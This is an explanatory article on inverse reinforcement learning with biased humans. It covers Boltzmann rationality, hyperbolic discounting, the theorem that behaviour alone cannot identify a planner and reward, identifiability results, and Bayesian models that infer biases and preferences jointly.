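# Learning human biases together with reward functions: what the experiments show

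## Why inferring what people want requires a model of their mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule. Rawat and Rust (2026) give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

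The main problem with that definition is the word "optimal". People put off work they care about, misjudge how long it will take and give in to temptations they had planned to resist. An algorithm that treats such behaviour as optimal will infer that people want things they don't. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate people's mistakes and wants jointly from data. It is still unclear how much of the model of human error can be learned from data and how much researchers have to supply.

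### A planner, forwards and backwards

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a small navigation task in which a simulated agent moves around a grid with walls. A few squares carry a positive or negative score. At each step the agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and every move has some chance of sending it sideways instead.

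The agent's position is the state, s. The move it attempts is the action, a. The transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) give the chance of landing on square s' after attempting a from s, and the reward function r gives the score. Squares, moves, transition probabilities and the number of steps available together make up what Shah and colleagues call the world model, w. A policy is a table of probabilities: for each square, how likely the agent is to attempt each move. The procedure that produces the policy is the planner, D, which takes in a world model and a reward function:

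π = D(w, r)

An optimal planner returns the policy with the highest expected total reward. A biased planner returns something else, and does so by a rule.

In IRL, the researcher knows w, observes the actions of a demonstrator (a person or simulated agent), and looks for a reward function that would have made the planner produce those actions. In the Bayesian version, the researcher starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of every observed action under the policy the planner produces for that function.

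Inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires a model of how it plans. Suppose an agent settles on a nearby square with a modest score, although there is a second square further away. If the agent plans optimally, the far square can't be worth the trip. If it looks only three steps ahead and the far square is out of that range, we can't infer anything about the far square from its behaviour. If it succumbs to temptation, it may have wanted the far square all along.

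### Random error

Most IRL methods don't assume perfect choice. They assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterward. The exponential turns a difference in Q into a ratio of probabilities, and the sign ∝ means the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. If the person has two actions whose Q values differ by 1, they take the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

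The Boltzmann formula has both theoretical and practical support. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive it by assuming that a person chooses perfectly but has tastes that include momentary shocks the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices, and under this interpretation the person makes no mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula from a person who settles for "good enough". It limits how far the average reward may fall short of the best, then spreads the probabilities as evenly as that limit permits. A larger permitted shortfall gives a smaller β. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, grant that models of this type predict behaviour in new environments without much data, provided that people are close to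 optimal.

What the formula cannot represent is a mistake that a person makes more often than not. For two actions a and b,

P(a|s) / P(b|s) = exp(β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)])

and for any positive β the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when a is the better action. Boltzmann people err, but never on balance. Now take someone who picks the worse of two options four times in five. The ratio is 4, so β times the difference in Q has to equal the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. That number is positive, and the only way to fit it is to rate the worse option as the better one. More data of the same kind makes the wrong answer firmer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit: a model could predict every cigarette and still miss what this person values.

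In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans worked through a numerical example in which Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings a reward R that the observer must infer, and each day's delay makes finishing slightly less valuable. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day, as people do. They ran Bayesian inference with a model of an optimal agent plus an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, that model put nearly all its probability on R being less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started, because the model could only explain the whole sequence as very noisy behaviour. A second model, which also allowed for one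 kind of procrastination, never assigned high probability to her not caring. This is a toy calculation, but the two failures are typical of models that treat mistakes as random noise. Such models either interpret a bias as a preference or treat the person as erratic and learn almost nothing about what they want.

The assumption remains standard. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes IRL methods as assuming an optimal policy plus decision noise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, uses the same formula. There β multiplies the difference in reward between the two answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), practitioners typically hold β constant, which amounts to treating every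 departure from the reward as uniform noise.

### The missed deadline

Shah and colleagues give an example of a mistaken belief. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who didn't account for the student's mistake could conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline.

Suppose the student wants to finish g days before the deadline and believes the writing will take b days, and so starts g + b days before the deadline. An observer sees the student start 30 days ahead, take 35 days to write the paper, and submit it 5 days late. The observer can work out that g and b add up to 30, but not what either one is. If b is 14, the student wanted to finish 16 days early and badly underestimated the work. If b is 35, the student estimated the work correctly and wanted to finish 5 days late.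 If b is 45, the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish 15 days late. All three explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

Standard IRL gives the second answer because it assumes that the person's beliefs about the consequences of actions are true. Adding random error to the start date doesn't help, because ten more papers by the same student would average out the noise and still reveal only the sum g + b, which could be split in the same ways as before.

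Students often underestimate how long their work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses and asked when they would submit. Those who had finished by the time the records closed had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Only 29.7% of the students met their own best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case estimate. Students who expected to take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. But most of the errors were in the same direction, which a symmetric noise term does not capture. Buehler and colleagues could establish this only because they had asked for predictions, since the submission dates alone would not have revealed what the students believed.

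### Four kinds of bias

Time inconsistency means that a person's ranking of two outcomes changes because time passes. The usual model is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. If k = 1 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, so the person prefers the $110. Thirty days later, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the preference has flipped. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage for each day of delay, never produces such a reversal. A naive agent plans as though its ranking won't change, so on the grid it sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the small reward.

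A short-sighted planner counts the rewards within a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) produce this behaviour by stopping the optimal planning calculation after h rounds. With h = 1, only the immediate reward counts. On the grid, such an agent walks straight to whatever reward is close.

Risk-sensitive people don't judge gambles by their average reward alone. A risk-averse person accepts less on average in return for certainty, and a loss-averse person gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. Chan and colleagues model both tendencies by replacing a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size with −c log(1 + r). A person with this reward curve prefers a sure 3 to a coin toss for 10 or nothing, although the toss is worth 5 on average. If c is above 1, the person also refuses any bet with equal chances of winning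 or losing the same amount. Chan and colleagues note in passing that planning with this curve is equivalent to planning optimally for a different reward function. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether caution is a mistake about what a person wants or part of what they want.

People can have false beliefs about the present state of the world or about the effects of actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed; an observer who assumes the person has full knowledge will conclude that they like walking. A person's beliefs about effects are called their internal dynamics model, which can differ from the true T. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling. If a move on the grid works 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as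 though it worked 97% of the time, and so walks along the edge of a danger zone that a better-informed person would avoid. The student with the paper is another example of someone with a false belief.

### How much of the planner to learn

Given a bias of one of these kinds, a researcher can leave more or less of it to the data.

The least ambitious option is to fix the bias in advance. The researcher specifies both its form and its strength, such as hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, and estimates only the reward function. Ordinary IRL with a preset β does this too, though its users seldom describe it as a theory of human error. The researcher learns nothing about the person's rationality from the data, and every claim about what the person wants depends on the chosen planner.

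Alternatively, the researcher can fix the form of each bias and estimate its strength. In the model by Evans and colleagues, the unknowns are the person's utilities, initial beliefs, discount rate k and noise level, plus a label for whether the person discounts at all and, if so, naively or with foresight. The observed actions update all of these jointly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for a simpler version in which β is the only feature of the planner to estimate. The researcher still has to assume a list of possible biases, a formula for each, and a prior over their strengths. If the person has a bias that isn't on the list, the fit has to attribute its effects to noise, to the reward or to the wrong bias. Even a single strength can be hard to estimate. In the Boltzmann formula β always multiplies Q, so doubling every reward and halving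 β leaves the choices unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, one whose values the researcher already knows.

The most ambitious option is to learn the planner itself. Shah and colleagues use a neural network that takes in a world model and a reward function and outputs a policy, with no list of biases. This still requires assumptions, because if the planner can be any function, even unlimited observations of behaviour don't determine the reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the demonstrator is close to optimal or the researcher knows the reward in some of the tasks. They call the assumption about planning in the same way strong, since people probably have different biases in different domains. *Learning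 the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of the work on human suboptimality, including that of Evans and colleagues, also assumes that the person's policy stays fixed over time, even though people learn.

### What would count as an answer

The main question is whether the model of human rationality can be learned from data along with the reward function, and if so, which parts of it. Accurate predictions of behaviour don't settle this, because a model can make them and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, even though the person values the goal and not the task.

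Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system also needs a model of the person's errors, so that it can identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano doubted that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour, and thought that what a human "really" wants might not be well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is less pessimistic about the prospect, but also holds that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of bounded rationality than the Boltzmann model.

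A convincing positive result would have to recover the right reward, checked against an independent record of what the demonstrator wanted. The estimate of the bias would have to come from the data, so that a demonstrator with a different bias would have produced a different estimate, and the result would have to hold in situations other than those that produced it. These conditions are hard to meet together. In a simulation, researchers know the true reward but have programmed the biases themselves. Real people have genuine biases, but their true rewards are usually unknown. Chan and colleagues gave this as a reason for simulating their demonstrators, since any list of people's "true" rewards would rest on assumptions about how those people err.

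## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

Any record of a person's behaviour is short and patchy, but even a complete one might not be enough to work out what the person wants. In a thought experiment by Christiano, an observer has a lookup table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem, because it removes every difficulty except the inference itself, but he thought it was still wide open.

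The table doesn't help identify mistakes because it records them in the same way as all other behaviour. Machine learning normally improves a model by checking its predictions and keeping whatever predicts better. Here the observer can already predict everything, so two rival accounts of the person's errors score equally well if both reproduce the table. Christiano therefore argued that ordinary training can't produce a model of those errors. Asking what the human brain optimises doesn't help either, since the likeliest principled answer is something like reproductive success. He made an exception for narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a crude error model is about right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't.

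### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned a large part of this argument into a theorem. Their observer knows the person's policy π completely and also knows the world model w. Since w stays the same throughout, we can shorten D(w, r) to D(r). A planner D and a reward function r form a compatible pair if D(r) = π, which means that together they reproduce everything the person does. The theorem states that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, whatever the policy. The proof takes four steps:

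1. Pick any reward function r.
2. Define a planner D_π that outputs π for every reward function it receives. This counts as a planner, because nothing in the definition requires a planner to use the reward.
3. Then D_π(r) = π, so D_π and r are compatible with the person's behaviour.
4. Step 1 put no restriction on r, so the same holds for every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call D_π the indifferent planner and describe their proof as trivial. Behaviour restricts the planner only slightly more than it restricts the reward. The observer can reject only planners that could never produce π, because any planner that outputs π for at least one reward function forms a compatible pair with that reward function.

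Watching the person in more environments doesn't narrow down the reward function. An indifferent planner can still ignore the reward and use a lookup table that maps each world model to what the person does in that world. Each new environment makes the table longer, but every reward function remains compatible with the behaviour.

Take the person who smokes every day, and reduce the situation to one choice between smoking and abstaining. The observed policy is to smoke. Three compatible pairs are:

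| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Smoke |
| Minimiser: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Smoke |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smoke |

An assistant that accepted the maximiser explanation would keep the person supplied with cigarettes. One that accepted the minimiser explanation would hide them, and one that accepted the indifferent planner with zero rewards would have no reason to do either. The zeros in the last row are arbitrary, since any other two numbers would fit equally well.

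Such a mistake could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assistant makes one choice between two actions. The largest possible loss is 2, from picking an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1. An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected loss of at most 1. The smoker's behaviour excludes no reward function, so an assistant that observes it still can't guarantee an expected loss below 1.

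A Bayesian observer faces the same difficulty. To work out how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function, the observer has to average its probability over every possible planner, weighting each planner by its prior probability. Those weights cannot come from the behaviour itself. An observer who gives more weight to planners that usually pursue their reward will conclude that the smoker likes smoking, while one who gives more weight to planners that give in to temptation may conclude that the smoker wants to quit.

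### Simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the implausible explanations of the smoker's behaviour. Nobody seriously believes that the smoker is a perfect minimiser, and the indifferent planner also seems contrived, because the behaviour it is meant to explain is written into it. Scientists usually reject contrived explanations by choosing simpler ones, such as a short formula over a list of all the data points.

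They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A program that describes a compatible planner and reward needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

The degenerate pairs come very close to that lower limit, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy with a few extra lines. In the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and returns the policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. In the maximiser, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives the minimiser. In a language that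 can express these constructions briefly, all three pairs are among the simplest explanations of the person's behaviour.

The trick with the signs also works on good explanations. Let D and r be the account of the smoker that a sensible judge would give, with all the right weaknesses in the planner and all the right wishes in the reward. Define −D as the planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward it receives and passes the result to D. Then

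(−D)(−r) = D(r) = π

and the new pair explains the behaviour exactly as well as the old one. Its description is longer by two minus signs at most. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish the sensible account from one in which the person wants the exact opposite of everything and pursues it backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two results for any language in which the conversions are short. They also conjecture, and argue informally, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to contain a lot of numerical detail about bias. In one experiment they discuss, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An adequate planner would have to specify the size of that effect for each product and each person. Much of this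 detail isn't in the policy, because it depends on what the judge counts as rational, and judges differ. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Whether or not the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity doesn't select the sensible account. If the conjecture is false, that account is still at best roughly as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own mirror image. If it is true, the wrong accounts are simpler and so are preferred. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so a sensible account that needs 100 more bits than the indifferent pair starts out 2^100 times less probable. Evidence can normally overcome such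 a difference, but it can't here because the two accounts always predict the same behaviour.

The choice of programming language raises a similar problem. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account and every other account needs an enormous program. In that language the theorem is false, and simplicity gives the right answer. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. In most uses of Occam's razor this doesn't matter much, because data eventually outweigh the constant. When all the candidates fit all possible data, more data can't outweigh it, so the choice of language decides the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages and admit that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. A researcher who picks a language because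 it makes the sensible account short must already know what the sensible account is.

Other definitions of simplicity don't do much better. A penalty on running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. A limit on the complexity of the reward alone permits the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and a limit on the planner alone permits the maximiser, whose planner is a one-line search. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a new degenerate pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of the states and the maximiser in the other half.

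Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might reveal what they want when their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob could beat her only with four tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his behaviour that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's algorithm and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, we could tell which she wanted. But we would first need to know which part of the algorithm represents the cards, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

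### Choices fix only differences in value

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem the planner could be anything. Economists usually assume a particular planner, and a smaller version of the problem remains. Rawat and Rust start from Boltzmann choice. If we set the rationality coefficient to 1 and take logarithms of the choice probabilities, we get

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The left side is observable, so the data determine the difference between any two Q values in the same state, but not the Q values themselves. Adding 10 to the value of every action in a state leaves the person's choices there unchanged.

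A Q value combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what the person expects to happen next, so the observer still has to separate the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Suppose there are two states and two actions. The reward function has four numbers, one for each action in each state. The beliefs add four more, the probabilities the person assigns to reaching the first state after each action in each state. The discount factor makes nine unknowns. The policy gives the observer only two numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. These can't determine all nine unknowns. Rawat and Rust's general formula gives 11 unknowns for this case, because it counts both probabilities in each belief even though they have to sum to 1, and it counts only two rewards, as though the other two were already fixed.

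To reduce the number of unknowns, many economic studies assume that people's beliefs match the real transition probabilities, which the researcher can estimate separately, and take the discount factor as given. That leaves four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities. If the researcher also knows the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, only two rewards remain unknown, and the data determine both. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards in a model that still fits the behaviour perfectly.

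They illustrate how little a perfect fit means with a reward function that anyone could write down without thinking about the person at all:

r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s)

To check that r̂ fits, suppose that every state has a future value of zero under it. Then Q(s,a) is the immediate reward, log π(a|s). In this model, a state's value is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over the available actions. Those exponentials are the choice probabilities, which sum to 1, so the value is log 1 = 0, as supposed. A Boltzmann chooser with these Q values takes action a with probability exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), so r̂ fits any policy exactly.

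The reward is still wrong. Written in terms of the true reward r, the discount factor γ and the true value of each state V, it equals

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E[V(s′)] is the value that the person expects from the next state. The formula has folded the person's hopes for the future into the reward for acting now.

Suppose someone can pay a toll to cross a bridge into town, or stay at home. The toll costs 1, and the town is worth 3 to this person after discounting. Crossing then has a Q value of 2 against 0 for staying, so a Boltzmann chooser crosses 88% of the time. The log-policy reward r̂ is −0.13 for crossing and −2.13 for staying. Only one action is available in town, so the person takes it with probability 1 and its reward is log 1, or 0. r̂ therefore implies that this person likes paying tolls and doesn't care about the town. The error is invisible as long as nothing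 changes. If the town closes and the bridge leads to an empty field, the real person pays the toll 27% of the time, but r̂ still predicts 88%.

It is one of a large family of rewards. Adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward, where h(s) can be any number for each state, gives another member. This adjustment, called potential shaping, doesn't change behaviour in the original environment, because whatever the person gains by entering a state they lose on leaving it. Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the family, and Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain predictions about changed conditions remain valid even though the reward doesn't. These don't include predictions of what the person does after the town closes.

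### People who discount hyperbolically

For an exponential discounter, the ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless in the original environment, because the same actions are optimal there under every reward in the family. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, showed that this does not hold for hyperbolic discounters.

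Skalse and Abate open with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0, and the person divides a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the results is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising and enjoying the results is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive agent buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and the same discount function, so an observer who doesn't know which kind of agent the person is can't infer the reward from the behaviour. For example, someone who never joins a gym may dislike exercise or foresee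 that they wouldn't go.

Skalse and Abate then give the observer this knowledge, along with the exact discount function. They define a Boltzmann version of each agent and study environments in which every episode ends after a limited number of steps. For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that the policy determines the Q values up to a constant in each state. The same result holds for exponential discounters, though each kind of agent calculates Q differently. Problems arise when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount function. Unless the two discount functions agree at every delay that could occur, there is an environment in which, for every reward function, a second one produces the same behaviour under the person's discounting but different behaviour under the other discount function. The two reward functions can also have different optimal policies under exponential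 discounting, unless the person discounts exponentially at the same rate.

The proof uses a corridor, which we can turn into a choice about school. A student can leave now for a job or stay for three years to get a qualification. The student discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t years away by 1 + t. Suppose the job is worth 10 and the qualification 12. Today the student values the qualification at 12/4 = 3, which is 7 less than the job. If instead the job is worth 20 and the qualification 52, the student values the qualification at 52/4 = 13, again 7 less than the job. Boltzmann choice depends only on the difference between these present values, so the student leaves school with the same probability in both cases. We could not tell which rewards were right even if we observed a million similar students.

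An adviser who wants to correct for the student's impatience would discount more consistently, say by 10% a year, which multiplies the qualification's value by 0.729 over three years. If the rewards are 10 for the job and 12 for the qualification, the discounted qualification is worth 8.7 and the adviser recommends the job. If they are 20 and 52, it is worth 37.9 and the adviser recommends staying at school. The observer knew exactly how the student discounts but still can't tell what the student would do without the bias, which is what a model of bias is supposed to help predict.

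Skalse and Abate's example uses a specially built environment, but a further theorem covers almost any environment in which choices affect where the person ends up. In those environments, the problem arises whenever the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, as the student's (1/2) and the adviser's (0.9) do. The theorems, which also cover short-sighted planners, show that a misleading rival exists for each reward function, but they don't establish how plausible that rival is. An observer could still reach the right answer if they had reason, independent of the student's behaviour, to think that a qualification can't be worth 52.

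### Restoring an answer, and the price

The most direct remedy is to observe people in tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer what players believe about their chances from the direction of their serves. Known rewards also help rule out the degenerate planners. If a researcher pays a volunteer to reach one square on a grid and then pays for a different square, a minimiser heads away from the money and an indifferent planner doesn't change course, so a volunteer who follows the money is neither. However, this kind of task reveals nothing new about what people want, because the researcher chose the reward. To learn what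 people want in other settings, the researcher has to assume that they plan in the same way when nobody is paying them.

Changing the environment can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021, according to Rawat and Rust, that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. In the example of the closed town, still paying the toll 88% of the time would have shown that the person liked tolls, while paying it 27% of the time would have shown that they did not. The two accounts of the student also predict different choices if the course lasts one year instead of three. With rewards of 10 and 12, the student values the qualification at 6 and still leaves, but with rewards of 20 and 52, the student values it at 26 and stays.

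That calculation relied on knowing how the student discounts. Without some assumption about the planner, the indifferent planner fits the behaviour in the second environment as easily as in the first. The observer also has to assume that the reward stays the same in both environments and that the person understands what has changed, since a traveller who hasn't heard that the town is closed will keep paying the toll.

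Comparing different people is another way to separate impatience from preference. Rawat and Rust report a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues, who showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors. If one expert ignores a distant prize and a more patient colleague goes after it, impatience is a better explanation than lack of interest, provided the two want the same things. That is easy to arrange for robots built to a common specification, but it is a substantial assumption about people, since those who plan for retirement may also care about different things from those who don't. Economists who estimate present bias from field data need similar assumptions.

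The remaining option is to assume that the person is close to optimal. This excludes the minimiser, which does as badly as possible by its own reward, but it has less effect on the other degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the maximiser's behaviour is optimal for a reward function that rewards whatever it does, and that any behaviour is optimal for the indifferent planner's reward, which is zero everywhere. An observer who searched only for the pair that made the person look most rational could therefore end up with either of these. To exclude them, the observer also has to restrict the reward, for example by attaching it to squares on the grid rather than to moves, and by requiring one planner to explain behaviour in many tasks.

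Even with those restrictions, the assumption is least reliable where a bias is strongest. It would again lead to the conclusion that the smoker who wishes to quit likes smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann nevertheless saw promise in a method that starts with a Boltzmann planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent, because the method requires the person to be nearly rational but doesn't require their errors to be random.

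All these remedies rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to Hume's argument that statements about what is don't imply what ought to be. They also observe that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to algorithms, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Their agreement suggests that a usable set of assumptions exists, though it doesn't prove those assumptions true.

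The theorems show that an observer can't learn what people want from their behaviour with no assumptions about the planner, or with simplicity as the only one. They leave open how much a weak assumption could achieve. One such assumption is that people do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random. Behaviour that beats random choice under some reward function does worse than random choice under the negative of that function. The assumption therefore rules out every mirror-image account that simplicity couldn't, without specifying any particular bias. It doesn't rule out the reward function that rewards the smoker for each cigarette. To reject that one, the observer needs a more specific idea of how people go wrong.

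## Explicit bias models inferred together with preferences

Evans and colleagues gave an observer a model in which people err in two ways, by discounting hyperbolically and by holding false beliefs. The observer has to infer both what a particular person wants and how strong each bias is in that person from a few actions.

Their examples are set on a grid of streets with several places to eat. Alice takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way, although an identical branch was closer to where she started. Her walk is a mistake whichever food she prefers, because she should have gone to the closer branch if she prefers donuts and kept walking if she prefers the café. Beth starts from the same spot and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

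### A preference that flips on the way

In this model, each restaurant gives the person an immediate payoff on arrival and a delayed payoff one step later. Suppose a donut is worth +10 at once and −10 a step later, when the person regrets it, while the café is worth −10 at once and +20 a step later. Without discounting, the donut totals 0 and the café totals 10.

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 divides a payoff d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café six. The donut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5, and the café is worth −10/7 + 20/8 = 1.07. Both values change as the person walks:

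| Steps to the donut shop | Steps to the café | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 3 | 5.00 | 1.50 |

The person sets out for the café and ends up eating a donut, although the payoffs never changed.

Evans and colleagues turn this into a model of planning with a formula that refers to itself:

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

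EU(s, a, d) is the present value of taking action a in state s after a delay of d steps. The first term is the reward for that action, discounted for the delay. The second term is the average value of what follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. Choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with EU in place of Q. When the person actually acts, d is 0.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent uses the delay d + 1, as though its later self would still see everything from today's distance. A sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, because that is how things will look when the moment comes. At the start of the walk, a naive agent imagines standing beside the donut shop and compares 0.5 with 1.07, so it expects to walk on. A sophisticated agent compares 5 with 1.5 and expects to go in. It therefore values the short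 route at only 0.5, the present value of the donut it would end up eating. If a detour puts the café eight steps away, the detour is worth −10/9 + 20/10 = 0.89, and a sophisticated agent takes it. (This assumes that the agent can't back out at the café's door, where −10 now and 20 a step later would come to exactly 0.)

False beliefs need one more change. Instead of knowing the state s, the person has a probability p(s) for each possible state, such as a 90% probability that the noodle shop is open. An observation o, such as a sign on the door, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

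p(s|o) ∝ p(s) p(o|s)

The person then chooses by averaging EU over the states they think possible.

### Inferring wants and weaknesses together

Let θ stand for the five unknowns in this model: the reward function r, the initial beliefs p(s), the discount rate k, the rationality coefficient β and the type of agent, Y. Then

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

This is the usual Bayesian version of IRL, except that the prior covers the biases as well as the reward. Evans and colleagues used a prior, P(θ), in which the components of θ are independent and each is uniform over a limited range. They divided the continuous quantities into a grid and evaluated every combination. They wrote each agent as a short program in WebPPL, a language that can infer which settings of a program probably produced a given example of behaviour. A researcher can therefore add another bias by changing the agent's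 program, without changing the inference procedure.

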